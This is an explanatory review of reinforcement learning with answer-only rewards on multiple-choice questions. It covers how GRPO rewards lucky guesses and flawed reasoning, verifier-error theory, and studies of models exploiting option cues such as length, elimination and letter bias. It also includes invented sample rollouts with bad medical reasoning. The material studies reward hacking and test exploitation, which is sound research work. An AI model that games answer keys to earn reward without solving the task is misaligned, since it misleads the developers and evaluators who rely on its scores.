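# Rewarding Lucky Guesses: Reinforcement Learning on Multiple-Choice Questions with Answer-Only Checks

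## How an answer key comes to reward guesses

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text. They give the model a question, let it write several attempts, score each one, and adjust the model's parameters accordingly. When a rule or program does the scoring, for instance by comparing an answer with an answer key or running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models. *Tulu 3* replaced the usual reward model, a second network trained to score answers, with a fixed verification function. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement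 learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards had become a standard stage of training by late 2026.

Most of these models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The verification function usually checks only the final answer, and a reward based on that check is called an outcome reward. Checking only the answer is reasonable for a long calculation that ends in an unusual number, since a model seldom reaches the number without doing most of the work. But a multiple-choice question lists the right answer among a few wrong ones, so a model can choose it without working it out.

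### Why developers train on multiple-choice questions

RLVR first spread in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Researchers use multiple-choice questions to extend it to other fields. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method would work in medicine using MedQA, a collection of questions from US medical licensing exams that includes 10,178 training questions with answers. MedMCQA is a similar collection from India's medical entrance exams. For *StructVRM* (2025), ByteDance researchers analysed real exam data and found that a program could verify the answers to about 63% of the questions. These included multiple-choice questions and questions with a single blank.

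The questions and answers can also come from reference documents instead of exams. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model of that name, lists 135,000 such multiple-choice tasks in scientific and technical subjects, more than the 121,000 tasks it lists for competition mathematics. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, used the same NVIDIA collection, including its multiple-choice questions, to test a way of tuning several training runs at once. NVIDIA has since applied the format to video. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a model sees 64 frames, picks an option and earns a reward if the option is right.

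Multiple-choice questions are attractive because they are easy to check as well as plentiful. An answer in the model's own words can be right and still fail to match the key, in which case training treats it as wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of an angle that the key lists as 90° and the model writes as 0.5π. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in rule-based checkers, reports that when these programs accept an answer in mathematics, it is right at least 99% of the time, but that they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general-science questions, they recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers.

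Single-letter answers avoid nearly all of this. *Patho-R1* (2025), on a model for pathology images, uses a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to extract the contents of the answer field, and accepts only the letters A to F. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics, converts the options in the key to standard labels, then matches answers against them. Such checks take very little compute and leave little room for dispute.

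Letter matching therefore rejects almost no correct answers, but it makes lucky guesses more likely, because the model picks from four or five options instead of giving practically any answer. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can exploit this by guessing at random or by eliminating obviously wrong options. Developers disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile, and the team behind the model Kimi k1.5 chose not to train on multiple-choice questions.

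### One training step

Zhang and colleagues print the following MedQA question, cut here from six options to four. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. Which treatment is best: (A) ampicillin, (B) ceftriaxone, (C) doxycycline or (D) nitrofurantoin? The answer key lists D. In testing, the text of the question is called the stem, and the three wrong options are called distractors.

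Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained a medical model called AlphaMed on questions like this one, using about the simplest form of the method. The model writes eight complete responses, called rollouts, to each question. Each rollout consists of a chain of thought and a final letter in a box. The model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, so one rollout may end in D and the next in A. A short program then compares each boxed letter with the key. A match scores 1, and a different letter or a missing box scores 0.

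Zhang and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule, with a score of −1 for any response that does not put its reasoning and its answer in the proper fields. This penalty concerns only layout, so a response with nonsense in the reasoning field still scores 1 if the letter is right.

Liu and colleagues then turn the rewards into changes in the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this algorithm, and Xu and colleagues describe it as a widely used foundation for training of this kind. GRPO compares each rollout with the others on the same question to calculate its advantage, a number that determines how strongly the algorithm will reinforce the rollout (if positive) or suppress it (if negative). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains advantage as how much better an action is than the average one in the same situation.

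Suppose four of the eight rollouts chose D. The average reward is then one half. The four that chose D scored above it and get an advantage of +1, while the other four get −1. (*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) works out the same pattern for a group of four with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0.) The algorithm then shifts the model's parameters to make the text of the successful rollouts more probable and the text of the others less so. Every word of a rollout, from the opening line of the reasoning to the boxed answer, gets the same advantage.

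Liu and colleagues put 64 questions through this procedure at each of 300 steps, for a total of 153,600 rollouts, and checked one letter in each. This training improved versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on all six medical benchmarks the team tried, though each version saw only 1,200 questions.

### Four rollouts with the same reward

The rewards in the example do not reveal what the four successful rollouts contained. Here are four invented ones that would fit:

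- "She has a bladder infection, and without fever or pain over the kidneys nothing suggests that it has spread. Nitrofurantoin works well in the bladder and is acceptable in mid-pregnancy. Doxycycline can harm the child's teeth and bones, the usual bacteria often resist ampicillin, and injections of ceftriaxone are more than she needs. D."
- "This is a question about treating a pregnant patient. The best treatment is D."
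- "Doxycycline is off limits in pregnancy. Ceftriaxone sounds like something for intensive care, and ampicillin sounds old-fashioned. That leaves D."
- "Burning urine in pregnancy means that the infection has reached the kidneys. Nitrofurantoin builds up in kidney tissue, so it is the drug of choice. D."

All of them earn a reward of 1 and get the same advantage, but only the rollout that recognises a simple bladder infection and justifies the drug has solved the question. The argument about the kidneys is wrong because the patient shows no sign of a kidney infection, and because nitrofurantoin does not reach high enough levels in kidney tissue to cure one. A model that learned this argument would choose the wrong drug for a patient whose fever and back pain do point to a kidney infection.

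A rollout is a false positive when its answer matches the key but its reasoning is wrong, missing or does not support the answer. A lucky guess is a false positive in which the model picked the right option by chance. The rollout that goes straight to D without a reason is a lucky guess if the model picked the letter at random. It could also come from a model that has learned the answer but doesn't explain it, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. The kidney rollout is a false positive but not a lucky guess, because the model reached its answer through bad reasoning rather than by chance.

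Elimination is harder to classify. Doctors routinely reason by exclusion, and ruling out doxycycline for a pregnant woman is good medicine. But the invented rollout also rejects a drug because of how its name sounds, which is not a valid reason, and it never shows that nitrofurantoin treats the infection. With better grounds for each exclusion, the same method could count as sound reasoning.

Real cases look much like the invented ones. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, gives the example of a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model selects the correct option, B, but in its reasoning it describes one pair as attracting, although the picture shows two south poles facing each other. The paper also calls this a false positive. Guo and colleagues call the rewards given to such answers "spurious rewards."

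*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that guessing should spread when only the final answer counts, because guessing and then checking the guess always beats giving up, and the objective does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it searched for. The study does not test this by training a model. The conjecture may not hold for blind guesses, since with four options they miss three times in four, and each miss can earn a negative advantage.

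### The same problem in 2022

Right answers with wrong reasoning were a known problem before the term RLVR existed. *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as a simplified form of earlier work in which models learned from their own reasoning. One example is *STaR*, in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write a short rationale for each question in a large set. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, retrained the model on those, and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for a rationale that led there. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to give the answer directly.

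Zelikman and colleagues found that their filter removed nearly all faulty arithmetic, because a faulty calculation almost always produced a wrong result. It was less effective on CommonsenseQA, where a random pick among the five options is right about 20% of the time and simple heuristics raise that to about 30% without any reasoning. An appendix gives examples of bad rationales that passed the filter. One question was where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree".

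Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness, to collect more usable rationales. This made correct answers with incorrect reasoning considerably more likely, and training on the bad reasoning kept the model from generalising, most visibly in arithmetic. The finding is a concern for later methods such as GRPO, which need some randomness because they learn nothing from a question unless its rollouts differ. However, GRPO also makes failed rollouts less likely, while STaR only discarded them. The STaR paper described filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem for tasks where chance alone often gives the right answer.

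Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two ways. The outcome-based version used the STaR procedure and checked only final answers, while the process-based version imitated complete solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Human annotators then checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems per model and found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. The annotators sometimes disagreed, so these rates depend on whether both had to object or only one. The first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%, which makes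 the direction of the difference more believable than its size.

One of the flawed solutions calculates how many face masks a man uses in two days. It multiplies correctly and gets 12, but its reasoning includes the statement that there are "2 days in a day".

These word problems had no answer options, and their answers were whole numbers. Uesato and colleagues point out that in mathematics a wrong step is unlikely to lead to the right result, so they expected faulty reasoning to reach correct answers more easily in other fields. A question with four options removes much of this protection, because even an argument unrelated to the stem has to end in one of four letters.

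## What a guess earns and how it moves the model

The damage from badly reasoned answers depends on how often they match the answer key and how GRPO uses the reward. Fairly simple arithmetic is enough to work out both.

### How often flawed reasoning hits the key

Guo and colleagues sort rollouts by whether the reasoning is valid. The probability of a reward is then the sum of two parts, where the vertical bar means "given":

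P(reward) = P(sound) × P(right option | sound) + P(flawed) × P(right option | flawed)

The second part is the spurious reward. They model its last factor, the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right option, as a mixture:

P(right option | flawed) = (1−λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing, which is correct with probability 1/n. The remaining weight is on flawed reasoning that favours some option, and s is the probability that it favours the right one. The invented rollout that rejected ceftriaxone because of how its name sounds is an example of such reasoning. The value of s is high when the distractors are weak and low when they match the model's misconceptions.

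If λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, flawed reasoning selects the correct answer on a four-option question with probability 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425. With ten options the probability is still 0.35, because extra options only make random guesses less likely to succeed. Better distractors that lower s to 0.2 reduce the four-option probability to 0.225, slightly below the 0.25 from blind guessing.

Suppose the model reasons soundly in 40% of its rollouts and picks the right option in 95% of those, missing the rest because of slips such as boxing the wrong letter. Sound rollouts then contribute 0.38 to the average reward. If flawed rollouts have a hit rate of 0.425, they contribute 0.255, which is about two fifths of the total. Their share falls to about a quarter at a hit rate of 0.225.

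The formula is better for explaining than for predicting. λ and s cannot be observed separately, because many pairs of values produce the same hit rate. Adding options can also change s, unless none of the new distractors is convincing. Guo and colleagues use the formula to motivate their training experiments, in which distractor quality mattered more than the number of distractors.

### What a success is worth in a group of eight

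GRPO calculates the advantage in two steps, and a common variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the second:

- GRPO: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards
- Dr. GRPO: advantage = reward − group average

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping it because dividing by it gives some questions more weight than others, depending on their difficulty. If k of G rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, and GRPO gives each success an advantage of √((G−k)/k). For groups of eight, the two formulas give these values:

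| Successes | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | Dr. GRPO, each success | Dr. GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 | −0.88 |

A lone success therefore gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. Larger groups allow higher values. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the advantage of a success grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero.

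The total effect on the model is less lopsided, because a lone success is only one rollout. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a GRPO update equals the average gradient of the successful rollouts minus the average gradient of the failed ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A rollout's gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes it more probable. The multiplier is 0.33 for a lone success and 0.5 for an even split. Dr. GRPO squares it, to 0.11 and 0.25, so a lone success has less influence relative to an even split.

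With eight rollouts, blind guessing produces at least one success in 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90% of four-option groups and 57% of ten-option groups. About two thirds of the ten-option groups with a success have exactly one, which gets the maximum advantage. On a free-form question that it can't solve, the model would normally fail all eight times, so every advantage would be zero and the question would leave the model unchanged.

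Bay and Yearick call a group silent when all its rewards are the same. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, using recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems. The training method DAPO discards silent groups and samples replacements. This removes most of the free-form questions the model has little chance of solving, but on four-option questions it would keep 90% of the groups in which the model only guessed.

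Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, checked whether rare correct answers come from sound reasoning. They sampled 32 rollouts per question from two Llama 3 models on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions with five options, and had a language model judge the reasoning. When only a few of the 32 answers were correct, the model seldom produced even one sound chain of thought. GRPO and Dr. GRPO therefore give their highest advantages to the correct answers most likely to rest on bad reasoning.

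In a further test, Schumann and Riezler grouped questions by how many of the 32 rollouts had succeeded. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 questions from each group, with one successful rollout per question, and measured the gain in accuracy on three datasets. The gain was small for questions with very few successes, rose steeply as successes became more frequent, and then declined as the questions became easy. This test had no negative advantages, so it measures how much imitating a success helps by itself.

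### What a lucky guess teaches

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) argues that giving a correct guess the same weight as a reasoned answer encourages the model to imitate lucky guesses. This is a fair description of a single group, but over many groups wrong guesses also count, and they discourage guessing.

When the model can only guess and nothing in its reasoning affects its luck, training on average makes the text of the guess neither more nor less probable. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and each text is equally likely to be a lucky one, so the expected advantage of each text is zero however many guesses succeed. In a group of eight with one success, for example, any given text has a one-in-eight chance of an advantage of +2.65 and a seven-in-eight chance of −0.38, which average to zero.

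Noise remains, along with an effect on the answer letter. Each actual update favours whichever text happened to be lucky. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size. They waste computation and can make a useless habit more common by chance.

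The letter's success, however, doesn't depend on luck. On the question about the pregnant patient, D always earns the reward, so every mixed group makes D more probable for that question, whatever reasoning comes before it. A model that sees the question often enough can memorise the letter, and in the AlphaMed training described earlier, each question came up about 16 times. Memorising the letter doesn't help the model on new questions, and if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, it doesn't create a general preference for one of them either.

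### When sound reasoning gains ground

Flawed rollouts usually differ in how likely they are to reach the right answer, and sound ones reach it more often than guessing or shortcuts would. Let q be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, a the probability that sound reasoning earns the reward, and b the probability that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is qa + (1−q)b. Subtracting this average from each reward gives sound rollouts an expected value of (1−q)(a−b) and flawed ones −q(a−b).

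The natural measure of progress is the log-odds of sound reasoning, log(q/(1−q)), which rise when sound rollouts become more common relative to flawed ones. In a simple model where training shifts only this balance, the log-odds change in proportion to a−b. Other factors, such as the learning rate, affect the speed of this change but not its direction.

With a = 0.95, the earlier hit rates of 0.425 and 0.225 give gaps of 0.525 and 0.725. A free-form question on which flawed reasoning succeeds 2% of the time has a gap of 0.93. Training on a four-option question with weak distractors therefore moves the model toward sound reasoning a little over half as fast as training on the free-form version. Guessing moves the model toward flawed reasoning only if b exceeds a.

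An error in the key can stop the reward from favouring rollouts that work the problem out. Sound reasoning then leads to an option that the check rejects, while a blind guess still earns a reward one time in four. The same can happen when the right option stands out so clearly that careless rollouts almost never miss it, which makes b about as high as a.

If the model can't solve a question at all, q is zero and every success comes from a flawed rollout, so GRPO has no sound reasoning to reinforce. On multiple-choice questions that the model can barely solve, most successes are still flawed. Suppose 2% of rollouts are sound and the rest are blind guesses. With four options, only about 7.5% of the successes are sound. If the question were free-form and flawed reasoning succeeded 1% of the time, about two thirds of the successes would be sound.

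### A theorem in favour of checking only answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem along these lines. It states that GRPO gives rollouts with correct reasoning a positive expected advantage and rollouts with incorrect reasoning a negative one, even though the reward depends only on the answer. In the notation used here, the expected advantages in a large group approach

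- (1−q)(a−b)/σ for correct reasoning, and
- −q(a−b)/σ for incorrect reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The proof needs two assumptions. The first, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, is that a is greater than b. They justify it by the logical habits that models pick up from large amounts of text. The second is that the group is large enough for stable averages and contains both successes and failures. They conclude that the share of correct reasoning rises steadily, and they expect a to rise and b to fall along the way, which would speed up the process.

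Logical coherence probably holds for most multiple-choice questions with a correct key, though with a narrower gap than in open mathematics. The expected fall in b is less certain, because b can't drop below λ/n as long as some flawed rollouts guess at random, and it may rise if the model gets better at spotting which option looks right.

Developers rarely use large groups, and averages over eight rollouts are unstable. This makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. In a group of any size, a success has the same expected advantage whether the model earned it or guessed it, and the same is true of a failure. When a exceeds b, sound rollouts succeed more often, so they have a higher advantage on average. If 2% of rollouts are sound, 85% of groups of eight contain none, and on a four-option question most of those groups still change the model.

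Requiring both successes and failures also offers little protection against guessing. Blind guessing among four options meets the requirement nine times in ten, and the theorem gives no guarantee on those questions because there is no correct reasoning to favour.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem averages over all flawed reasoning. Suppose 10% of rollouts are sound and succeed 95% of the time, 30% eliminate options on poor grounds and succeed half the time, and 60% guess blindly among four options. The average reward is 0.395. Flawed rollouts together average 0.33, so their combined share falls, as the theorem requires. But the eliminating rollouts average 0.5, so GRPO reinforces them along with the sound ones until the overall average passes 0.5. If a question has no sound rollouts, training replaces blind guessing with elimination on poor grounds.

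Wen and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO could reinforce a bias from earlier training if the bias happens to produce right answers. Their evidence comes from mathematics problems with whole-number answers, where b is low. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 such problems and had a smaller model judge the reasoning. Among rollouts with the right answer, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the reasoning was still flawed.

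*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a related result for a puzzle about two separate chains of linked points. The model is given a starting point and must name the end of the chain that contains it, and it is rewarded only for the final answer. The puzzle suits the proof because a model can't produce the answer in a single step, which gives a step-by-step procedure a clear advantage. Many multiple-choice questions lack this property, because a model may be able to answer correctly by picking an option that looks familiar.

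### Guessing as an error of the verifier

The theory of verifiers that make mistakes was developed mainly for computer programs whose tests miss some bugs. It also applies to multiple-choice questions if the target is valid reasoning rather than the right letter. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the choice of target to the designer.

Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier by J, the rate at which it accepts good solutions minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If "good" means soundly reasoned, J is a−b. In their analysis of GRPO, bad solutions die out when J is positive, the model drifts when J is zero, and bad solutions take over when J is negative. A low but positive J only slows learning, so training with a J of 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

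To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts each, and deliberately falsified some of the rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps the results were as follows:

| J | Bad solutions accepted | Good solutions rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
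| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. A four-option question with strong distractors (a = 0.95, b = 0.225) would be close to the second row. In the two rows at 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J, which is a concern because guessing causes false acceptances. The runs were too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up.

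Longer training may never make up for a weak signal under some common settings. Many developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that bad solutions then settle at a level above zero, where the reward and the penalty balance. That level depends on J. The effect of wrong rewards also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4.

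The theory's main weakness is that it treats errors as random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that random errors at moderate rates only delayed learning. They also trained two models on sums with decimals, using a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word as well as correct answers. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it, kept most of their correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code-like text and made up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

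Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether outputs that show it tend to be truly better or worse than average. A common behaviour that goes with worse answers leads to collapse. One that goes with better answers can also spread, but learning then stalls because almost every rollout earns the reward and the groups stop providing a learning signal. The verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. In another test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

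Guo and colleagues' formula contains both kinds of error. The term λ/n is random, since training can't make a blind guess more likely to be right. The term (1−λ)s comes from preferences that the model can learn to use more often. If the right option tends to be the longest, for example, choosing the longest option works like the word "Certainly", except that it is rewarded only some of the time. That difference matters, since *Checking the Checkers* reports that Egashira and colleagues found the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

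On a single question, though, a habit of picking options by their appearance either always gives the right answer or never does. Where it works, it earns as much reward as sound reasoning. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several ways of answering are equally well rewarded, the one that was most common at the start crowds out the others. If a language model begins training with a strong habit of picking by appearance, that habit would crowd out sound reasoning on the questions where it works.

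Errors that arise naturally may be milder than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose weak tests let some faulty programs through, with J well above zero. As the theory predicts, training did not increase the share of false positives in any of the three families tested. The share drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up that ran twice as long.

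## How models choose the right option without solving the question

A model with flawed reasoning does better than blind guessing only when something in the options points to the right one. Most evidence about these clues comes from tests of fully trained models, in which researchers change the form of a question and compare scores.

### Routes to the right letter

The most familiar method is elimination. Suppose a question asks which animal lays eggs: a dog, a horse, a whale or a platypus. A model that knows that the first three bear live young can choose the platypus without knowing anything about it. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this selecting the "least incorrect" option.

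A model can also work backwards from the listed values, trying out the options instead of setting up and solving an equation. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a question about a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide, with a diagonal of 5√5. The options for its area are 2500, 2, 50 and 25. An area of 50 means sides of 5 and 10, and 5² + 10² = 125, which is the square of the diagonal.

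A model can choose the right option after a wrong calculation if its result is closer to that option than to the others. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on 670 problems, once with answer options and once with instructions to write a program that computes the answer. When the program's result was far off, the same model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its value was not among the options.

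Models can also use cues in the wording or length of the options. Exam writers tend to make the right answer longer by adding qualifications to prevent disputes. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) tests whether models rely on length by padding one option with irrelevant detail, such as describing Paris as a city of art and fashion while giving only the names of Berlin, Madrid and Rome. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that, in models that take images, length often outweighs the picture when the options differ only subtly. Grammar can also reveal the answer. If the stem ends in "an" and only one option starts with a vowel, a model can choose that option with little use of the rest of the question.

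A model may also favour a position or letter. If it picks C whenever it is unsure, and C is right for 40% of those questions, it gets 40% of them right without knowing the answers. Spreading the right answers evenly over the letters brings this accuracy back to chance.

A model can also find the answer by comparing the options, even when the question stem is missing. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, or because the other three are hard to dispose of, which suggests that the question is about recycling.

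### Scores with the options and without them

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much seeing the options helps a model answer correctly. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to graduate-level science. In one set-up, the model saw the question and its options, reasoned, and picked a letter. In another, it saw only the question and had to produce the answer, which a program marked. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

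Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The difference was larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before every answer. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

Luck accounts for part of such a gap, so Raman and colleagues subtract it. With k options, they define exploitation as

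E = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k−1)/k

A model might score 90% with four options and 60% without them. If it solved 60% of the questions and guessed randomly on the rest, it would score 70% with options, so E is the remaining 20 points.

Reasoning models generally had higher values of E than other models. Among reasoning models, size did not predict exploitation, and the three highest values came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect, because scores with options can hardly rise above 90%, while better models keep improving without options. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions without options, so adding them could raise its score by at most 23 points.

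Picking the option nearest to a wrong result explains only some of the gain from seeing the options. It accounted for about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, but more than 80% for two small Gemma models. The timing of the options mattered more. When models had to reason before seeing the options and then name a letter immediately, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-form performance. This setup doesn't normally work with reasoning models, because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear.

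The strict marking probably inflates the gap somewhat, since rule-based checkers reject some right free-form answers. But the gap remains where free-form marking is reliable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on hard competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two marks often disagreed, and in 85% of those cases the model was right only when it had options.

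The wrong option a model picks also often misrepresents the mistake it made, according to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. Even when distractors are written to catch particular misconceptions, the model's choice may therefore point to the wrong one.

### The same questions in three forms

Lei and colleagues also tested whether the model reasons at all. They took mathematics questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad collections of exam-style questions, and rewrote each one in two other forms. The yes/no form proposes an answer, such as an area of 50 for a rectangle, and asks whether it is correct. The free-form version asks for the area without proposing an answer. Qwen3-32B answered all three forms with its thinking mode switched off, and a second model judged whether the text before each answer contained any reasoning steps.

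| Form | Accuracy | Answer only, no other text | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple-choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Free-form | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

Removing the options lowered accuracy by 25 points but hardly changed how often the model reasoned. So on these questions, the options mostly helped a model that was already calculating, perhaps by letting it work backwards or pick the nearest value. Only the yes/no form made reasoning rare. Accuracy on that form is also less impressive than it looks, because a coin toss would get about half of the questions right.

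A wider comparison covered six models and used separate benchmarks for multiple-choice and free-form questions. When Lei and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning, the share of multiple-choice responses with visible reasoning fell from 46% to 5%, and accuracy changed only modestly. On free-form mathematics, 62% of responses still contained reasoning, and accuracy fell by about 15 points in the models whose thinking mode can be switched off completely. The free-form questions came from different subjects, which may explain part of the difference. The study also measured only written reasoning, and a model can compute a good deal without writing it down. Even so, an answer-only reward on multiple-choice questions seems to provide little incentive for written reasoning.

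### From 4 options to 32

If options help so much, adding more of them should make a question harder. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, a benchmark built from law exams at the University of Zurich, tested this on 385 questions. Each question presents five legal statements, and each option names a combination of them. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the longest version lists every possible answer. The stem and the order of the statements stayed the same throughout. All seven models lost accuracy, including these four:

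| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the decline to guessing and reliance on spurious signals, but partial knowledge could also produce much of it. A model that is sure of two of the five statements and has no idea about the rest can discard 24 of the 31 wrong combinations. Guessing among the remaining options, it will be right about 70% of the time with four options and 12.5% with 32. Gemini's score on the full list is roughly what a model would get if it judged each statement separately with 81% accuracy. So the four-option score exaggerates how much law a model knows, but that doesn't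 mean the model knows none.

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son ask models to find the one misspelt sentence among up to a hundred Korean sentences. Few subjects have enough plausible wrong answers for questions with that many options.

### Hiding the question

In an options-only test, the model must choose an answer without seeing the question stem. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on this task and tested it on held-out questions. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. On a revised version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with two options each, it reached 83%.

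Before that training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The size of the gain is the more worrying result for anyone who trains on multiple-choice questions, because it shows that rewarding the right option was enough to teach the model to use cues in the data. However, Chandak and colleagues withheld the question stem, so the model had only the options to learn from. A model that can read the question may never learn to depend on such cues.

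Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions, and did so without training them for this task. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions with four options. Letting the models reason before answering improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

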